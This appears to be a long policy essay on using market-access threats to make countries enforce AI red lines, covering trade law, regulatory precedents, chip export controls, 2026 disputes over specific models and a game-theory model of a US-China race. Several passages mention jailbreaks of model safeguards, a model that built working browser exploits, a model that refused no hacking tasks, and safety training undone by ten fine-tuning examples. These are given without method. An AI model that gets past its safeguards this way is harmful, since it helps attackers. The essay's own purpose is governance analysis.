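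The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where a red line might matter most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two studies use different tests and models, so their different results don't show a trend. Both also leave out unreleased models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the closed developers' true lead is probably longer.

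A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model today is likely to be available for download within a year, unless open-weight developers remove it or hold the model back. Certified countries could require their own developers to do so. The IAIO's licensing rules would include safeguards against unauthorised copying of weights, and a strict standard could forbid the open release of a model that crossed a red line. Downloadable models with the dangerous ability would then come from countries that had not joined the scheme.

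Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. A ban on Z.ai's paid services in member countries would not have prevented either result.

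Free release also weakens the threat. A developer that gives its models away may earn little abroad, which brings its country closer to the case in which members buy only 5. The threat keeps some force because open-weight developers do have some sales. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service for 12 days before it released the weights. A ban would cost it that income in member countries, but the model would still circulate there.

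Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can reduce safety. If governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to private copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where regulators see less. There is good evidence that people evade controls. Gomes notes that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. But evasion would make a ban counterproductive only if the hidden use did more harm than the open use it replaced, and the smuggling figures don't show whether it does. They do suggest that members should offer outsiders' customers an affordable, lawful substitute.

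### Remote services and hidden ingredients

A company can run a closed model in a data centre in an uncertified country and serve customers in a member country over the internet. Members could order payment companies, app stores and network operators to block the service. This would remove most of its business customers and most of its revenue, as the threat of exclusion requires. Blocking would not stop a determined user with a foreign account, and it might not stop a reseller who passed customers' questions to the banned model and returned the answers under another name. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt.

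The chip ban has a similar gap, because a developer that cannot buy chips can rent them remotely in another country. The IAIO's rules would address this by requiring licensed data centres to refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. But the data centre would have to recognise when a customer is a shell company that an unlicensed developer has registered in a country in good standing.

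Products made using AI are harder still to check. Trager and colleagues propose that members require any AI used to develop an imported product to have been trained in a certified country. Suppose a carmaker uses an uncertified AI agent to write its braking software. The finished car contains ordinary code and no AI model, so an inspector could take it apart and find no sign of the uncertified AI. The importer would need truthful records from the carmaker and all its suppliers.

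Timber certifiers face a comparable problem, because legal and illegal wood can look the same, so they track the wood from owner to owner. Models are harder to trace, because a company in a certified country could download an uncertified model, retrain it slightly and sell it under a new name. Regulators would then have to decide which country had trained it. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and its users increasingly make modified versions. Even tiny modifications can be dangerous. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

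Members would have to choose how far down the supply chain to apply the rule. Covering only the models that customers deal with directly would be fairly practical, but it would miss a carmaker that used AI to develop its cars. Extending the rule to every use of AI in development would affect a large share of world trade and so cost members more.

### Systems that nobody sells

A developer might keep its most capable model in-house and use it only to speed up its own research. Self-improvement would most likely begin with this kind of internal use. Because the developer earns no export revenue from the model, banning it from foreign markets would cost the developer nothing.

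Certifying countries has an advantage over certifying products. The IAIO's licences would apply from the start of training, even if the developer never sold the result. If a country let one company train an unlicensed model in secret, it could lose its certificate. That would hurt every exporter in the country, so exporters would have a reason to want a strict regulator.

Countries would also have a reason to want a regulator that keeps violations quiet. If a regulator reported a violation, its own country might lose 40 in foreign sales over one company's misconduct, so the regulator would be tempted to settle the matter privately. The IAIO could reduce that temptation by treating a violation that a country reported and punished as evidence of good enforcement, and by excluding countries only for violations they hid or ignored.

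Systems that a state builds for its armed forces or spies fall outside the scheme. Auditors might not know how a country governs them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* left out defence rules because governments often do not publish them, and an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

### Auditors under pressure

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common ways for certification to fail. The certificate may not reflect what its holder does, or the holder may meet every requirement without achieving the certificate's purpose. For example, a country could pass an excellent licensing law but give the regulator only five staff. Or its regulator could check every training run above 10²⁴ operations while more efficient developers reached the same capability below that threshold.

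Good auditors could catch both problems, but they would need information that the design deliberately keeps from them. National regulators would hold the developers' secrets, and the IAIO would judge the regulators largely from outside. Secrecy would also make it hard to set standards. To choose a sensible compute threshold, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best algorithms were, which leading developers guard closely. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could sometimes accept a standard recommended by a state without hearing the technical reasons. Other members would have to trust the recommendation, and might suspect that the state had written the rule to suit its own companies.

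The auditors would also know that excluding a large country could deprive the other members of their best models and most of their chips, whereas excluding a small one would barely affect them. A director who feared that the organisation would collapse could repeatedly give the large country another year to improve. Trager and colleagues consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for leading nuclear states. That might persuade those states to join, but it would also let them help run the organisation that judged them.

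Auditors would find it easier to give an honest verdict if penalties were milder. A failed audit could lead first to extra checks on a country's products, then to a ban on its most capable models, and only much later to a complete ban, so auditors could report a fault without starting a trade war. But a government that valued *g* highly could put up with the early penalties for years.

### Would trade law allow it?

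Trager and colleagues argue that both bans would appear to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, although they note that lawyers dispute whether those rules cover AI. Their conclusion is defensible but optimistic, because no WTO panel has ruled on a ban of this kind and older cases support both sides.

The first obstacle is trade law's rule against discrimination. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), an advantage that a government gives to one member's goods must go "immediately and unconditionally" to similar goods from every other member. The agreement also generally forbids import and export bans. A ban based on the laws of a product's home country conflicts with both rules. In 1952, a GATT panel ruled against Belgium for exempting goods from a levy only if they came from countries with a family-allowance system like its own. Admitting one chatbot and banning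 another with the same abilities because their home countries' laws differ could pose the same problem.

The rules on technical standards help somewhat, because they let governments set requirements for safety and national security that restrict trade no more than necessary. A requirement that follows an international standard is presumed to meet this test. Trager and colleagues expect that the IAIO could write such standards, but whether they counted as international would depend largely on who could join. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. A closed club of allies would face the same objection. The rules also deal with products and how companies make them, so it is uncertain whether they extend to the quality of a foreign regulator.

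An AI model that customers reach over the internet is probably a service, so a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, would apply. It forbids discrimination between foreign suppliers in most sectors, but obliges a government to open its market only in the sectors it has listed. Many rich countries have listed computer services, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a 1990s entry for data processing covers an AI agent. The agreement lets governments recognise some countries' licences and certificates, as long as other countries get a fair chance to show that theirs are as good.

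If a ban breaks one of these rules, a government can still defend it as necessary to protect human life or health. WTO judges would consider how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as important, but the ban's contribution to that aim is more doubtful. A complainant could point out that anyone in the importing country could download the banned model for free, so every way around the ban would also weaken its legal defence.

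The complainant could suggest testing each product as a milder measure. Members would have a good answer if the danger lay in unreleased systems, because testing the exported product would not show how its developer supervised those systems. Their answer would be weaker for a red line on help with weapons, where the danger is in the product itself.

The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme as their own, had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries, and had kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught by turtle-safe methods. The United States then asked for programmes of comparable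 effectiveness and tried to negotiate more widely. The Appellate Body upheld the revised version in 2001.

A country can therefore sometimes make access depend on foreign regulation. But the 1998 ruling counts against punishing a careful developer for its government's failings, which is how jurisdictional certification is supposed to exert pressure. Members could reduce the risk by letting developers in uncertified countries submit to direct inspection by the IAIO. Trager and colleagues already allow for such monitoring as an optional addition. Direct inspection would be fairer and easier to defend, but developers that used it would have less reason to press their governments to join.

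Members could also invoke national security. GATT allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as those involving military supplies or an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, but a WTO panel decided in 2019 that judges may check whether those circumstances exist. A ban on selling advanced chips to a military rival would have a fair chance of passing that check, much better than a ban on office software from a friendly country with a weak regulator. A binding decision of the UN Security Council would give members a stronger legal basis, because GATT exempts action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, but any permanent member could veto the decision.

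A government that lost its case might not have to obey the ruling. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, so the losing side can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The European Union and China have agreed to use arbitration instead for appeals between them, but the United States has not joined that arrangement. The winner of a case between the EU and China could therefore eventually get permission to retaliate with tariffs, which would add to the economic cost of the members' threat.

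## Has closing a market worked before, and who could do it for AI?

Since the late 1980s, governments have spread common rules on ozone-damaging chemicals, money laundering and airline safety by threatening to close their markets. The threat worked best on countries that needed the enforcers' business and could afford to comply, and none of the three schemes had to overcome determined resistance from a great power. For AI, the United States can cut off advanced chips, and the European Union can keep products out of its large market, but neither makes access depend on whether a country enforces red lines like those in the Beijing statement.

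### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members by 1990. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and extended the import ban to products containing them. A non-member could avoid the bans if the members agreed, after seeing its data, that it was fully complying with the protocol.

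Members judge compliance mainly from each country's annual figures for production, imports and exports, which a committee of ten governments reviews. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors later helped pay to close its factories.

Diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, although chemists had first warned about CFCs 13 years earlier. Every member of the UN had joined by 2009. South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade threat. Duncan Brack writes in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) that it had been expanding its own CFC production but decided to join after considering the trade measures. It joined in 1992.

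Money also mattered. In 1990 rich members promised developing countries a fund of $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. Because the threat and the money arrived at about the same time, nobody can say how much of the change came from each.

CFCs were an easier target than AI. Customs officers could test for them, their manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell, and no military expected them to decide a war. Products made with AI are more like goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 the Montreal Protocol's members concluded that they could not feasibly ban such goods. Customs officers would face the same difficulty with a car whose braking software was written by an uncertified AI agent.

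### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. Officials from other countries visit each country and grade its laws and, since 2013, how well those laws work. The task force puts countries with serious failings on one of two public lists. Those on the "grey list" have promised to fix their faults by agreed dates. The task force asks all governments to make their banks apply extra checks to business with countries on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, to restrict that business.

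Private banks do much of the punishing. They often apply extra checks to customers in grey-listed countries, even though the task force does not ask them to, because those customers could expose them to fines. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

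The task force wrote its first recommendations in less than a year but did not publish its first list until a decade later, in June 2000. The list named 15 countries and territories, and four of them, including the Bahamas and Panama, had done enough to be removed within a year. The task force gave the Philippines until 30 September 2001 to act or face penalties, and the country's president signed a law against money laundering on 29 September. Russia, also on the first list, passed its law that August and was removed in 2002.

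This is better evidence than the Montreal record that a threat can change laws, because the countries acted under public deadlines and had no comparable fund to draw on. Changing what banks did was harder. In 2022 the task force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still enforced them poorly. North Korea, which has very little foreign banking to lose, has faced the strongest penalties since 2011 and has not complied.

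The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. International payments pass through banks that keep records, and most of those banks need access to dollars. Downloading a model involves no comparable intermediary. The task force has never listed a G7 country. That may be because the G7 countries have better rules, but they also helped write the standards and help decide which countries are listed. The leading AI states would probably have similar influence over an AI auditor.

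### Airline safety audits

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots as long as the country that issued them meets minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether national regulators have the laws, inspectors and licensing systems to enforce those standards. ICAO publishes the results but has no power to stop anyone from flying.

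The United States and the EU add the penalty. American officials assess a country's regulator. If the regulator fails, none of the country's airlines can add flights to the United States, however safe each one is, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The EU can ban a single airline or every airline a country licenses. Of the three precedents, this is the closest to jurisdictional certification for AI.

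Delegates wrote the Chicago Convention in about five weeks, but ICAO's mandatory audits did not begin until 1999. The United States had already started its own audits in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and 73 people died.

Several countries have reformed their aviation regulators after failing safety audits. The United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023 and regained the top rating that September. After ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand in 2015, Thailand set up a new regulator and made its airlines qualify again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025. Both governments fixed faults that the auditors had identified, so the audits probably caused the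 changes. The threat of losing market access is less effective where a state lacks the money or skill to comply. Airlines from the Democratic Republic of Congo were on the EU's first list of banned airlines in 2006 and were still on it in 2025.

An airline that flies to a country has to land there and meet its rules, but an AI developer can run its most dangerous model without ever selling it abroad. Aviation auditors also had half a century of detailed standards to apply, and crash investigators repeatedly showed them which ones mattered. AI auditors would start with no agreed threshold for any of the Beijing red lines.

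### The EU AI Act

To use this kind of threat over AI, a government has to control something that other countries want and cannot easily get elsewhere. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich by world standards, and its AI Act comes closest among laws in force to making market access conditional on limits.

The EU AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. They include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images, and most uses of AI to read the emotions of workers and students. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. All eight bans are mainly red lines on how people use AI, and none covers AI systems that self-replicate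 or seek power.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026 and can order them to withdraw a model from the market.

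The EU AI Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and it can also apply when a system abroad produces results that people use in the EU. But it exempts military systems, as well as research and development that takes place before a product reaches the market, which is roughly where the danger from self-improvement begins.

In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and gave AI built into products such as medical devices an extra year. The same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. The EU therefore added a red line while loosening its ordinary risk regulation, which supports the idea that governments find narrow bans easier to agree on.

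The delay came during a period of American pressure. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies. In December the US trade representative named European companies, including the software firm SAP and the AI developer Mistral, that might face restrictions in retaliation for the EU's digital rules. Both threats concerned digital regulation in general, not the AI Act specifically. European companies had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards that the high-risk rules depended on were late. The pressure may have contributed, but these other reasons are enough to explain the delay. Trump's threat was conditional market access in reverse, because a country could lose access to chips for regulating American companies too strictly.

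Legal scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of EU rules to spread, either because companies apply them everywhere or because other governments copy them. There is some evidence of both for AI. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes special duties on high-impact uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI by risk and bans some uses.

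The evidence against this is at least as strong. South Korea did not copy the EU's list of bans, and its maximum fine is about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, and Canada's comparable bill died in January 2025. Meta refused to sign the code, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies can also split the market instead of changing a product everywhere. For example, Meta's licence for some of its models that handle images excluded users based in the EU.

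The EU could therefore make foreign developers that want European customers follow procedures. It is more doubtful that it could make a foreign government accept a red line. The EU has few leading AI developers of its own, so much of the harm from excluding the United States would fall on European users, and the US government has already threatened to retaliate.

### American control of chips

The United States has more control over supply. Its companies design most of the advanced AI chips, and its export rules cover many chips that factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make with American technology. Since October 2022 it has used those rules to keep the best chips from China, citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. The rules do not depend on how well the buyer's country regulates AI, so China could not qualify by adopting a stricter safety law.

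The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closer to conditional access. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips without a national limit. Most other countries could import roughly 50,000 each by the end of 2027, or twice as many if their governments agreed to align their export controls and technology security with the United States. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. Data-centre companies could get higher limits if they met security standards.

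That scheme had most of what conditional market access needs: a limited supply, published tiers that countries could move up, and a reward for changing national rules. But a country moved up by preventing theft and resale, and could do so without limiting what its own AI systems did. Friendly countries also took offense, since Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were all in the middle tier.

The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation". The administration has since made separate deals. In November 2025, for example, it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security conditions. According to *Reporting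 Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Chinese AI conference, the Commerce Department was aiming in July 2026 to replace the rule by the end of September.

US rules on selling AI chips to China have changed repeatedly. According to the think tank Brookings, the US banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy it. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered sales of a better chip, the H200, case by case, and the US government takes 25% of the price. The US government still bars Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

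Washington has also suspended or held back export controls for the sake of trade. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Six weeks later it suspended that rule until November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The main blacklist, the Entity List, stopped growing. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) points out that a list without new names gradually loses its value, because smugglers keep switching to new intermediaries. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a government committee had approved additions, but Washington did not publish them while it weighed the risks to trade.

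Graylin thinks that the US chip controls measurably hinder Chinese developers but that tightening them further would now achieve less. Chinese engineers described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best, and developers still train their leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips that they reach through partners abroad. Their engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but they don't show whether threatening to withhold chips can make a country adopt safety rules, because the US has never offered China access to chips in return for adopting such rules. Several people told Graylin that scarcity makes safety worse, since a developer short of chips will cut back on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a shortage does give developers a reason to test less.

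### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for a few trusted cybersecurity partners, had fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

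The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government's stated reason was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to military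 intelligence. Harvard Law Review notes that this rule is an odd fit for the order, because the rule concerns a short list of countries while the order covered foreigners from everywhere.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, seems to have prompted the order. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. If those tests are right, foreign intelligence services could get in China whatever the order denied them, at least as far as the Amazon technique was concerned. The concern was more reasonable for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better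 at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders also questioned the process. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked what factual basis the department had for finding an unacceptable risk. The head of US export controls later confirmed that other agencies had conducted no review and told a House committee that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

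The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. According to the German broadcaster DW's summary of Lutnick's letter, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

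The episode served both safety and national advantage. The government saw a possible danger, closed a market within days and reopened it after the developer had strengthened its safeguards, much as a safety regulator would. But the order covered only foreign nationals, even though an American criminal posed the same risk as a foreign one. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the talks were meant to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which other countries do not necessarily share.

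Any future market rule on AI also faces a legal doubt, because the United States, which has the most developed export controls, may lack a clear power to control access to a model that stays on American computers. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives answers but not the trained parameters. Harvard Law Review explains that American regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls and have said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the department's position.

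### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of secretly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using more of them in Thailand.

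*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that answers from Fable 5 were used to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared, and AI researchers disagreed about whether that was long enough to use its answers in training. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that others pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

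China replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), which called the accusations baseless and a "double standard" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The statement's American translators observed that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled others' models while arguing that everybody does it.

US officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with them. The news site The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, says the administration decided instead to concentrate on making American models more competitive after an outcry from Silicon Valley. Nearly 200 start-ups had written to the government that they depended on Chinese open models because they could not afford the best closed ones. CEPA,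 a think tank, reports that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft also opposed a ban. Members of a certification scheme could expect the same resistance.

Under the White House's August framework for testing frontier models, companies can volunteer closed models for government review, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework leaves out open models.

The dispute was mainly about competitive advantage. Officials led with accusations of stolen technology and smuggled chips, although SaferAI's results for another Chinese open-weight model could have supported a safety case. The accusations are serious if true, and enforcing export controls is a legitimate aim, but a ban on those grounds would have applied to safe and dangerous Chinese models alike. It could also have locked in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *The secret Trump administration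 battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warned.

### China's reported plans for its own models

On 7 July 2026, nine days before K3's release, Reuters reported that China might restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. According to Trivium China's summary of the report, *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* adds that the talks covered closed and open-weight models, some of them not yet released.

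The reports rely on anonymous sources, and there is no official Chinese text to check them against. In Shanghai that month, developers told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* concluded that nothing had been decided. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any restriction in force by early December did not stop China's best open model from leaving the country.

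The clearest hint of what a Chinese rule might look like comes from legal scholars whose conclusions appeared in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. They suggested simple registration for routine open-source software, security checks for more sensitive tools, and keeping the most powerful systems inside China or unreleased, according to Quartz (2026). Withholding a dangerous model from everyone protects the public, while keeping it for domestic use protects China's lead, and perhaps its security, but doesn't protect people in China from misuse by Chinese users.

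Trivium's analysts think Beijing wants the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington already has. Officials were also worried that someone could use Mythos to attack Chinese systems. Both explanations make security a real motive, but nobody can say how much it would matter compared with advantage until China publishes a rule. In public, Xi Jinping argued against restriction. Ten days after the Reuters report, he urged countries to encourage open source and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

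### Would other countries trust a safety-based market rule?

A country about to lose access to a market will ask whether the safety standard is a pretext. It can check whether the enforcers published their criteria beforehand, apply the same limits at home, and offer a predictable way to regain access.

| Measure | Were the criteria public beforehand? | Do the enforcers accept the same limits? | How does a country or company regain access? |
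|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, though poorer members had more time | Join, or show full compliance |
| FATF lists | Yes | Yes | Complete an agreed list of reforms |
| US aviation assessments | Yes | Yes, the same international standards | Pass a new assessment |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Meet the Act's requirements |
| US chip controls on China | Partly; officials decide many licences | No | A licence or a political deal |
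| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | No, Americans were not covered | An agreement with the Commerce Department |

The measures closest to the frontier of AI do worst. They may still be justified, because a state may have good reasons to deny a military rival the best chips and cannot always announce its concerns in advance. But each measure gives other governments reason to expect that whoever controls a market will use that control for its own benefit. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the sudden loss of Fable and Mythos disrupted foreign companies and governments and strengthened the wish for independence from American technology, which helped China promote its free models. Fortune (2026) reported that even Japan, a close ally, suggested it might turn to OpenAI.

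Graylin found people in Shanghai willing to cooperate on AI but doubtful that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. Several of them, without prompting, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on nuclear inspections. The United States has similar reason to distrust China if China restricts exports of its own models while condemning other countries for doing the same.

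A market rule based on red lines would need a safety test with some independence from the governments that gain from the result. If outside auditors decided that a Chinese regulator had passed, the United States would have to sell China the chips. It would also have to accept a finding that its own regulator had failed. It would lose the freedom it now has to tighten or suspend chip licences, or to bargain with them in trade talks.

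## Why do the United States and China not bind themselves?

The United States and China could both gain from a shared limit on the most dangerous AI work. But each fears limiting its own work while the other continues, and neither can yet reliably check what the other is doing. By early December 2026 they had agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to any limits.

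### A simple model of the race

Suppose two governments each choose between limiting their most advanced AI and racing to improve it. A catastrophe would cost each of them 20. Its probability is *p* if one country races and *q* if both do. The numbers are only illustrative, and each government's payoff depends on what the other does:

| | The other limits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It limits | 3 | −20*p* |
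| It races | 5 − 20*p* | 2 − 20*q* |

If the United States and China both limit AI development, each gets a payoff of 3 from slower, safer progress. If only one races, it gains more but risks a catastrophe that would also harm the other country, which gets none of the gain. If both race, neither gets far ahead and the danger is greater.

When the risk is low, with *p* at 0.05 and *q* at 0.08, a lone racer gets 5 − 1, or 4, and a lone limiter gets −1. If both race, each gets 2 − 1.6, or 0.4. Each government does better by racing, whether it expects its rival to limit (4 against 3) or to race (0.4 against −1). Both therefore race and get 0.4, although each would get 3 if both limited.

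Now raise *p* to 0.15 and *q* to 0.18. A lone racer gets 2, a lone limiter gets −3, and each gets −1.6 if both race. Limiting is now the better reply to a rival that limits (3 against 2), but racing is still the better reply to a rival that races (−1.6 against −3). The choice depends on how likely each government thinks it is that the other will limit. If that probability is *x*:

- limiting pays 3*x* − 3(1 − *x*), which is 6*x* − 3
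- racing pays 2*x* − 1.6(1 − *x*), which is 3.6*x* − 1.6

Limiting is better when 2.4*x* is more than 1.4, so a government needs to be at least about 58% sure of its rival. If *q* stays 0.03 above *p*, the required confidence falls as the danger grows:

| Chance of catastrophe with one racer (*p*) | Confidence needed before limiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing is always better |
| 0.11 | 88% |
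| 0.15 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 41% |

With these payoffs, promises are useless if *p* is below 0.10, because each government would want to break its own. Once *p* is above 0.10, a government would want to keep its promise if it believed the other would too.

### What the model leaves out

Suppose the two governments disagree about the risk, and one believes the lower pair of estimates while the other believes the higher pair. The first will race whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, will race too, because racing gives it −1.6 and holding back gives it −3. An agreement can therefore fail because one government thinks the risk is low, even if the other is frightened.

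Belief in a decisive lead has a similar effect. If a government values winning alone at 10, because the winner could dominate the other militarily or economically for decades, it expects 7 from racing alone in the higher-risk case, and racing is again always better. Any prize above 6 has this effect in that case, but nobody knows how large the real prize is.

The countries also start from unequal positions. An agreement that froze the present situation would favor the leader, so suppose it were worth 4 to the leader and 2 to the follower. In the higher-risk case, racing alone is also worth 2, so the follower would gain nothing by limiting, even if it were certain that the leader would do the same. The leader, meanwhile, worries that the follower will use the pause to catch up in secret.

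Private companies build most of the leading models, and they don't weigh the risk as a government would. A company that kept the whole gain of 5 but bore only a quarter of the loss from a catastrophe would expect a payoff of 4.25 from racing alone in the higher-risk case. A promise between presidents would therefore need domestic laws to back it.

The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out the fact that governments deal with each other repeatedly. A country that breaks a promise this year can lose something next year. This gives both the United States and China a reason to keep their promises, unless one of them expects an early lead to protect it from retaliation.

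### What Washington says and does

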